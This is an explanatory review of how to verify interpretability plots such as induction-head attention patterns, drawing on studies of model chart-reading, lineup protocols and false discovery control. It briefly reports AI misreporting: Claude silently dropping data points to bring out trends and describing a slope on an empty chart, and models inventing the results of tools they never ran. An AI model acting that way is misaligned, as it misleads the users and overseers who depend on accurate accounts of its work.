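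The same study offers a little evidence that naming the expected thing makes a model less accurate. When the researchers added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the altered image, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 percentage points. An attention plot titled "Induction head" has the same kind of label. The drop is small, but the subjects were easy to recognise without the label, and a name might matter more for a pattern the model would not otherwise identify.

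Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped, and showing them examples of altered pictures didn't help. Removing the background helped much more, raising average accuracy to 38.14 per cent and cutting the share of usual answers to 35.12 per cent. For an attention plot, a comparable step would be to crop out the title and labels and show only the relevant cells, though nobody in this study tried that.

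All five models date from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year. Other researchers have since built tests around the same conflict between what a model knows and what the image shows. *CounterCount* (2026) tests counting with pairs of pictures and marks the region of each that contains the evidence, so testers can see more precisely where a model goes wrong.

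### Finding faults and repairing them

A prompt can list faults to look for instead of describing the expected pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026) did this with 57 rules of chart design, such as not using different hues for ordered data. They generated 2,000 charts in Vega-Lite, a text format for describing charts, and used a logic program to determine exactly which rules each one broke. The models received the list of rules, the chart's description and up to 50 rows of its data. The prompt asked them to name the violations and allowed them to reply that there were none.

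The researchers scored the replies with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where precision, P, is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall, R, is the share of real violations that the model reports. A model that finds every violation but raises one false alarm for each would score 0.67. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the seven models, scored 0.678. GPT-4o scored 0.529. On some of the subtler rules about perception, scores were below 0.10.

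When the researchers also supplied the picture, Gemini's score rose to 0.716 and GPT-4o's to 0.564, while the scores of two smaller models hardly changed. The picture added surprisingly little to the description, since Sinnona and colleagues say every violation was visible in it. Gemini did better on charts that people had published online, scoring 0.743 from text and 0.778 with the picture. However, those charts broke only 16 of the rules, and some may have resembled the model's training data.

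The models were far better at repairing violations than at detecting them. When the prompt named one broken rule and asked for a corrected chart, Gemini fixed the violation 94.3 per cent of the time and an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, 86.3 per cent. Repair was the easier task, because someone had already found the fault and the model had to deal with one rule instead of checking 57, though Sinnona and colleagues describe the asymmetry as surprising. In an automated loop, the inspecting model has to find the fault itself. If it wrongly reports that the stripe is missing, a capable coding model may well add one.

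When repairing charts, both models also sometimes changed more than the named rule required. A chart that satisfies every rule on the list can still show the wrong numbers.

### Right answers from wrong readings

An inspecting model may approve a sound plot for a bad reason, and readers can't tell this from its verdict alone. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, looked for such cases in figures from scientific papers. They wrote four-option multiple-choice questions that require combining evidence from several panels, such as finding a material in one panel and its measured response in another. They asked 15 models to answer and briefly explain their choices.

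For 251 of the questions, they then checked whether each explanation named the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, correctly located that object in the other panel, and read the value there correctly. An answer counts as fully supported only if it passes all four checks. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct and fully supported | Correct answers containing a factual error |
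|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.9% | 57.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 46.2% | 19.1% | 48.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 56.6% |

The last column is a share of each model's correct answers, not of all its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5.4 mini but fewer that the figure supported, so the choice between them depends on which column matters. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A guess on a yes-or-no question such as "Does this plot look right?" is right half the time if sound and faulty plots are equally common, so even more correct verdicts could rest on a wrong reading.

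Every model erred most often in reading the value, but some models accurately read the wrong part of the figure. When asked about mouse cells, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B picked the human group and correctly found the longest bar in its plot. The equivalent error for attention heads would be describing head 7 correctly when the question was about head 8.

Lu and colleagues tested two remedies on 57 questions. Telling Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and conditions to look for, without revealing the value, raised its success at finding and reading the right value by 22.81 percentage points. Adding enlarged sections of the figure barely helped that model, but other models gained most from having both. Telling an inspecting model where to look therefore seems useful, and a developer can do this without saying what should be there, for example with the prompt "Report the darkest cell in row five."

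Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged the explanations using reference answers that people had reviewed, so the error rates include any mistakes it made. The 15 models tested did not include Astra, and several were small or inexpensive versions, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models read figures.

### Similar pictures and related models

Automatically measuring how closely a generated chart resembles a reference picture may not avoid these problems. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, warn that visual similarity doesn't measure fidelity to the data. They cite work on editing scientific charts in which standard measures, including the structural similarity index described earlier, failed to capture whether an edit was correct. For example, mislabelling head 7 as head 8 changes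 only a few pixels but assigns the finding to the wrong head, whereas a new colour scheme may change nearly every pixel without changing the data.

Baseline images avoid some of this, but a coding agent that makes a new figure has no approved image to match.

Ding and colleagues also object to using one unreliable model to certify another's charts. In the studies they review, chart-reading models did much worse after mild changes to the questions or figures, and described things that weren't there when asked about information missing from the chart. The risk grows if the same model, or a closely related one, both draws and inspects the chart. Research on written text has found that language models give higher scores to text they recognise as their own. They may not favour their own plots in the same way, but a model that misunderstands induction heads when it writes the code is likely to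 misunderstand them when it inspects the plot. Ding and colleagues say that a panel of models reduces such bias only to the extent that the models really differ.

### Asking for a pattern to stand out

The user's request can introduce an expectation before the inspection. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, watched 20 people with no training in visualisation use ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars. In 17 of the 60 sessions, participants asked for a chart that emphasised a particular pattern, such as one to "clearly show the differences between regions". The researchers marked these requests as potentially problematic because a chart made to show a difference may exaggerate it.

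Lee and colleagues did not find that this happened, and they call exaggeration a risk, not a demonstrated effect. Sessions with such requests were no worse on most measures of chart quality. But those measures mainly covered design faults and usability, so they might have missed a well-made chart that overstated a difference. A researcher who asks a coding agent to "make the induction stripe clear" takes the same risk, but is more likely to notice if the agent changes the colour scale.

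The study gave firmer evidence that users and software let faults through. Of the 178 charts that ChatGPT produced, the researchers judged 42 unusable or hard to use. ChatGPT identified none of these as a problem, though in 30 cases it suggested an optional improvement. These figures don't measure how well ChatGPT inspects charts, because the study had no separate inspection step. Participants tried to verify the data only three times. Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings that were almost identical except for their opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other. Inspecting either chart would have revealed this difference only if the chart stated whether it showed averages or totals.

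The researchers later gave the opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both produced charts with fewer design faults. But Claude sometimes left out data points without mentioning it, in some cases apparently to bring out regional trends. In another case, it referred to "the strong downward slope you see" when the chart on screen was empty. Claude presumably based this on the data or general knowledge about cars, and its description would have been reasonable if the chart had appeared.

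### Giving the model the numbers

The plotting program already has the array behind the picture, so a model doesn't need to read the data from the image. Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates of the points as text. On the basic questions, this substantially improved LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision but made little difference to InternVL3, which could already read most coordinates. On questions about correlations, clusters, the shape of a curve and outliers, with between 16 and 128 points, adding the coordinates made all three models worse. A long list of numbers evidently doesn't help a model that has to judge the overall pattern without doing calculations.

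A model that can run code can avoid that judgement by calculating the induction score described earlier, which takes a few lines. For an ideal head, the score drops from 1 to 0 if a bug moves the stripe one column to the left. The result is the same every time and doesn't depend on the plot's title, colours or size.

None of these studies compared a model looking at a plot with the same model running a program on the plotted array. Vo and colleagues came closest by letting o4-mini use tools to crop, enlarge and analyse the altered pictures. Accuracy rose only from 23.18 to 25.08 per cent, but the model used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions, and it did better when it spent longer using them. A developer who wants a calculation should therefore require one instead of leaving the choice to the model, and should keep the program's output, because Ding and colleagues describe cases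 in which models made up the result of a tool they had never run.

The program can still be wrong, because a model writing the test can misplace the stripe as easily as a human programmer can. But a person can read the code and try it on the six-token example, while there is no similar way to check a model's verdict on a picture.

Some faults, such as overlapping labels, unreadable text or an empty frame, appear only once the picture exists. A vision-language model may be useful for finding these, and its errors do less harm here because a person can see the problem at a glance. Measurement can replace some of this inspection. *Demonstrating chart-plot* (2026) presents a tool that measures properties such as font size, width and aspect ratio. When a check fails, the tool returns the name of the problem and the value that caused it, so the coding model can correct the chart without relying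 on another model's description of the picture.

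## How can inspection and automated tests be combined?

Automated tests can apply the same rule to every attention head in a model, but they can miss faults that nobody thought to write a rule for and that a person might notice. Researchers can combine the two methods by having a program choose the pictures and hide from the viewer which ones should show the expected pattern. Experiments comparing people with programs give this approach some support, although they used ordinary statistical plots, not attention patterns or saliency maps.

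### When the viewer's beliefs help

Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024), in *Trust Your Gut*, asked 222 people to judge relationships such as the one between time spent on social media and hours of sleep. Participants stated what they believed, saw a plot of 7, 15 or 30 data points, and then gave a revised estimate. Two programs used Bayes' theorem to estimate the same relationships from the same data, one starting from the participant's stated belief and the other from no prior belief.

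The programs did better than people when the sample was typical of the true relationship. The program with the participant's belief came 2.13 times as close to the truth as the participant, and the other came 3.82 times as close. People did better than the two programs, by factors of 1.73 and 4.04, when the sample's correlation differed from the true one by 0.4. They apparently discounted plots that looked implausible, so unusual data misled them less easily.

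However, the "true" relationships were the average opinions of 61 crowd workers, and the researchers generated the data from these. Participants who ignored a misleading plot and stuck to common opinion therefore tended to be right. Misleading samples shifted participants' estimates about 40 per cent less on topics where the crowd workers had agreed with one another. A researcher who is wrong about an attention head would not be helped by ignoring the plot, and doing so would be confirmation bias. The participants were also overconfident, and their estimates varied more than those of either program.

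### Hiding the real plot among others

A lineup tests whether a viewer can pick out a plot of the real data from null plots, which are made from data that lack the pattern in question. Buja and colleagues proposed this protocol in 2009, and Wickham and colleagues presented it to visualisation researchers the following year. A program draws one real plot and m − 1 null plots in the same style and puts them in random order. The viewer, who doesn't know which plot is real, picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lack the pattern, the chance of picking the real plot is 1/m.

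With 20 plots and three independent viewers, the chance that at least two pick the real one is

3 × (1/20)² × (19/20) + (1/20)³ ≈ 0.007.

This figure is too low if all three viewers see the same lineup, because they may all pick the same odd-looking plot. If they always agreed, the chance would be 1/20, the same as for a single viewer.

*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2023) used lineups to compare people with conventional statistical tests. The lineups contained residual plots, which show how far each data point lies from a regression model's prediction. If the model is sound, the points scatter evenly around zero, whereas a curve or a changing spread suggests a fault. The study collected 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 lineups from 443 people. It included 36 lineups of only null plots to calibrate the significance calculation.

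In the lineups with the most readable plots, the conventional test for missed curves detected them in 69 per cent of cases, and viewers detected them in 32 per cent. For uneven spread, the figures were 76 and 56 per cent. With one exception, the conventional test also found every fault that viewers found.

Li and colleagues consider the viewers' lower sensitivity an advantage, because the tests also flag faults too small to matter in practice. They base this partly on their own reading of example plots. The argument doesn't apply well to debugging, where a stripe one column out of place may look like a minor flaw but means that the head attends to the wrong token.

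More usefully, the viewers did not need to know what kind of fault to look for, whereas the test for missed curves has a setting that determines which shapes it can find. With the recommended setting, the test did much worse on a curve with many bends than on simpler ones, although a higher setting improved its performance.

Lineups can also stop viewers from reading too much into a plot. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) shows residuals that form a triangle, which usually indicates uneven spread. The regression model is correct and the triangle comes from the distribution of the input values, but the conventional test wrongly reports a fault. Null plots made from the same inputs would have a similar triangle, so a viewer would have little reason to pick the real plot.

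The 2024 paper is mainly about replacing the human viewers with a computer-vision model. The researchers trained the model on 80,000 simulated residual plots to estimate how far each plot was from a sound one. On the lineups from the earlier experiment, the model was more sensitive than people but less so than the conventional tests. It agreed with those tests in about 86 per cent of cases for uneven spread and 80 per cent for missed curves. The model, the people and the conventional tests all agreed in only about half the cases.

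*Automated residual plot assessment with the R package autovi* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents the residual-plot model as a software package, developed partly because lineups take even more human effort than reading single plots. Someone could train a similar model on simulated attention patterns. Unlike a general vision-language model, it would learn from plots with known answers. However, it would need every plot in the same style and might miss faults that the simulation left out. It would also need null plots for comparison, since the residual-plot model was least accurate on plots with no fault and tended to rate them as worse than they were.

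### Which null plots to use

A researcher could make a lineup for a saliency map by placing the trained network's map of the gazelle photograph among 19 maps from copies of the network with random weights. If the method produces the same outline whatever the weights are, viewers can't tell which map came from the trained network. They also couldn't tell if the method produced only noise, even though such a method can pass a randomisation test.

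A failure in this lineup shows that viewers can tell little about what the network has learned by looking at the map. It doesn't prove that the map is independent of the network, because maps can differ numerically in ways that people can't see.

Random networks are less useful as null comparisons for an attention pattern. Their attention is often spread nearly evenly across tokens, so viewers would pick out a positional head as easily as an induction head.

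A better lineup for the induction stripe uses the same head in every plot and changes the text. The real plot uses a block of ten random tokens repeated once, and each null plot uses 20 random tokens with no repetition. The researcher removes the token labels, which would give the answer away. An induction head produces the stripe only in the real plot, while a positional head produces it in all 20 plots, leaving viewers to guess which is real.

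Even this lineup doesn't distinguish induction heads from other heads that react to repetition. A duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, would also produce a plot that stands out, so a program has to check that the stripe is in the right column. Drawing faults can also go unnoticed, because a shifted column or a saturated colour scale affects all 20 plots.

*Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that viewers can compare the real plot with only a finite number of null plots. The result therefore depends on which null plots the program draws. The paper also says that people would not use a lineup in practice if a conventional test were available. A program can calculate a score for induction heads, so lineups are more useful for patterns that nobody can yet define, such as the nested squares that Katzy and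 colleagues found.

### Estimating how many matches are false

A researcher who scores thousands of features needs to know how many of the best matches are accidental. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false matches among the selected ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features.

Each knockoff should have the same relationships with the other features as the original, but no additional information about the answer. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative, using both the originals and the knockoffs. For feature j, the score is

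Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the weight the classifier gives to the original and β̃ⱼ the weight it gives to the knockoff. If the original adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. The method selects features with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold for which

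(1 + number of features with W ≤ −τ) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ τ) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar set the target rate, q, to 0.1 and tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences. The method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. For the ratio to stay below 0.1, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. A rate of 0.1 is an average over many repetitions, so more than 10 per cent of these 129 features could be false. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that behave like the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which can't reproduce features that are often exactly zero.

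The paper describes the 75 per cent of features that were not selected as noise or spurious correlations. However, the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so some of these features may carry a weak signal or duplicate information from another feature. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds associations rather than causes, so selection does not show that the language model uses a feature.

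### Would another analyst reach the same conclusion?

Researchers can also get a false match by trying different settings until one produces the expected result. Even if they try only one, another reasonable setting might have led to a different conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens in automated searches for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence.

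He listed 18,480 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. They differed in the search method, how the software switched off connections, the altered text, the performance measure, the size threshold, the prompts and the random seed. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where the behaviour was and how widely it was distributed.

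If N analyses produce claims and n꜀ of them produce claim c, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1)).

Mahale found that the disagreement between analyses, F, was 73.2 per cent. The most common claim, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour was spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, was that it involved only a few components, mainly in late layers. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent.

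Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and only by whether they were mainly in early, middle or late layers, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Random sets of connections of the same sizes disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time, so the search found some information about location.

These figures may overstate how much careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the claims came from circuits with ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about half of the examples right. An analyst who checked whether a circuit could perform the task would have rejected many of these circuits. On the other hand, the settings came from a single software library, so the study leaves out other reasonable choices. It also covers one model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second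 model.

Mahale proposes that companies submit such a claim to a regulator only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses support it. His most lenient standard is 80 per cent, about twice the share for the most common claim here. A researcher can report the same kind of share for an induction head. Three block lengths, two scores, and separate choices about whether to include the start token and the first column give 24 combinations. A head that passes in all 24 is better supported than one that passes in 13, even if the published plots are identical.

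### Running checks through the same analysis

A check can miss a fault if it uses a different analysis from the one that produced the result. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B, and A comes first in two of the runs. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but the first measurement in every run is 10 and the second is 20. The measurements are then 10, 10, 20 and 20 for A, and 20, 20, 10 and 10 for B. The averages are equal, so a conventional test finds no difference.

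A classifier that learns from three runs and predicts the fourth gets every answer wrong, so its accuracy is 0 per cent instead of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If A comes first in the fourth run, the training data contain 10, 20 and 20 for A, and 20, 10 and 10 for B. The classifier learns that A has higher values, but in the fourth run A is 10 and B is 20.

A researcher might suspect that participants' reaction times explain this result. If reaction times also depend only on trial order, a conventional test on them would find no effect, but the same classifier would again score 0 per cent and expose the problem. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the main analysis on the experiment's design variables, on control data and on simulated data with no effect.

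For an induction head, the equivalent is to run the null cases through the entire process, including the score, the excluded cells, the choice of the best head and the plot. A random network could pass a separate check that its average induction score is near zero, even if the process always shows the best of 144 heads and that head sometimes has an accidental stripe.

### A procedure for A B C A B C

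The following procedure combines human inspection with automated tests. The table lists the faults each step can catch and the effort it requires. These entries are judgements based on how the steps work, because nobody has measured the procedure as a whole.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the prediction | A criterion that changes after the results are in | A badly chosen criterion | Time before there is anything to show |
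| 2. Test the code | Swapped axes, shifted stripes, saturated colours | A method that measures the wrong thing | Programming time, mostly at the start |
| 3. Run null cases | A stripe without induction | A rival explanation that no null case represents | Repeating the whole analysis |
| 4. Score all heads | A lucky or hand-picked example | Behaviour that the score doesn't cover | Computing time, which grows with the model |
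| 5. Inspect plots blind | Faults that nobody wrote a test for | Differences too small to see | The time of people who haven't seen the results |
| 6. Intervene on the model | A head that matches but has no effect | A head whose work another head can take over | Extra runs for every head and type of removal |

The researcher writes down the prediction before opening any plots. They draw the ideal matrix for A B C A B C, including the resting cells, and predict how far the stripe will move when the block grows to four tokens. They also state what would refute the hypothesis, such as a stripe that stays two places back or appears in text without repetition, and choose the score and its threshold. Mahale went further by drafting two abstracts before his main analysis, one for each possible outcome, so that he could not present either as a surprise.

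The researcher tests the scoring and plotting code by running it on the ideal matrix and on a version with intermediate values. They then introduce the faults described earlier and check that the tests fail. If the code misplaces the stripe in a matrix with a known answer, there is no point in interpreting its plots of real heads.

**Null cases** are best run in order of computing time. The quickest is an artificial matrix for the positional head described earlier, which should fail the test when the block is longer. The next is text without repetition. Randomised copies of the model come last, because 20 copies multiply the computing time by about 20, which is manageable for GPT-2 but demanding for a large model. Text without repetition also tests a more relevant alternative.

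Six tokens are enough to test the code but too few to search for heads, because accidental matches are common. The researcher therefore scores every head on longer random blocks and on ordinary text. They can adapt the knockoff formula to roughly estimate the share of matches that are false. If 12 heads pass the threshold on repeated text, and two pass at the same positions in text without repetition, the estimate is (1 + 2) ÷ 12, or 25 per cent. This estimate lacks the guarantee of proper knockoffs, but it would suggest that some of the 12 may be positional heads. Any figure should use different texts from those used to select the head.

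**A colleague then inspects plots blind.** A program mixes plots of the best heads with plots of randomly chosen heads, cases where the best heads failed, and plots with deliberately added faults. Without knowing which is which, the colleague marks the plots that contain a stripe and notes anything odd. The added faults show how much the colleague overlooks, much as Li and colleagues included obvious lineups in their 2023 experiment to identify participants who weren't trying.

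The failed cases may be the most informative, because they can reveal behaviour that the score leaves out, such as the rhyme matching that researchers found with HeadVis. The plots have no labels at this stage, so someone must look at the final figure again to check that it names the right head.

An induction head should help the model predict B at the second A. To test this, the researcher intervenes on the model by removing the head, measures how far the probability of B falls, and compares this with the effect of removing other heads. They repeat the test with longer blocks, since a positional head could also help on a six-token sequence. They should also try more than one method of removal, because results can differ between methods.

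If the steps disagree, the pattern of results can help locate the fault, which is harder with only a plot or only a score. A high score with a blank plot suggests that the plotting code chose the wrong head or colour scale. A clear stripe with a low score suggests an indexing error in the scoring code, perhaps because of the start token. If the score and the plot agree but removing the head has no effect, the code may be correct, and the head may be unimportant or another head may do the same job.

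### Reporting the checks

Readers need to know how a visualisation was made and checked before they can judge it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for methods that divide a prediction among input features, including many saliency methods. The first items define the question, including which model output is explained and what the input is compared with. Others cover the method's mathematical assumptions and sources of randomness. In the last three, researchers report the result of a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

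One item on the checklist is that authors should state whether they kept the signs of the values when drawing the visualisation, and whether they rescaled, clipped or smoothed the values. These choices can determine the result of a test, as the treatment of signs did for Integrated Gradients. The checklist doesn't cover attention patterns or circuits, but this item would be just as useful for them.

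Sarpong and Commey give two sample reports, each a paragraph long. Running the checks takes longer than writing such a report, and a short entry can make a weak check look reassuring. In one example, a method passes the randomisation test because its results have a similarity below 0.1 to those from random weights, but pure noise would usually pass too.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want other researchers, not only the original authors, to check results. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for replications, failed experiments and criticism, which the community could use to develop guidelines. They also propose software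 that would record which evidence each claim depends on, so that a claim could be marked as doubtful if its evidence later failed.

Their initial guidelines resemble several steps in the procedure above. To prevent cherry-picking, they ask researchers to test random or complete sets of data and report the failures. They also ask for null baselines and interventions.

Lan and colleagues answer the objection that fixed standards could discourage new methods in a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They concede two objections that are harder to answer: exhaustive tests on the largest models may need too much computing power, and researchers gain little recognition for checking other people's work. Their proposed platform would depend on volunteers, and they had not yet recruited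 any users.

The objection that checking takes too much effort applies more to some checks than to others. A written prediction and a test on the six-token matrix take little effort for a model of any size, and testing on text without repetition requires only a few more runs. Blind inspection by several people and repeated interventions are much easier to justify for a plot that will support a published claim or a decision about whether a model is safe to use than for one that only helps a researcher decide what to try next.
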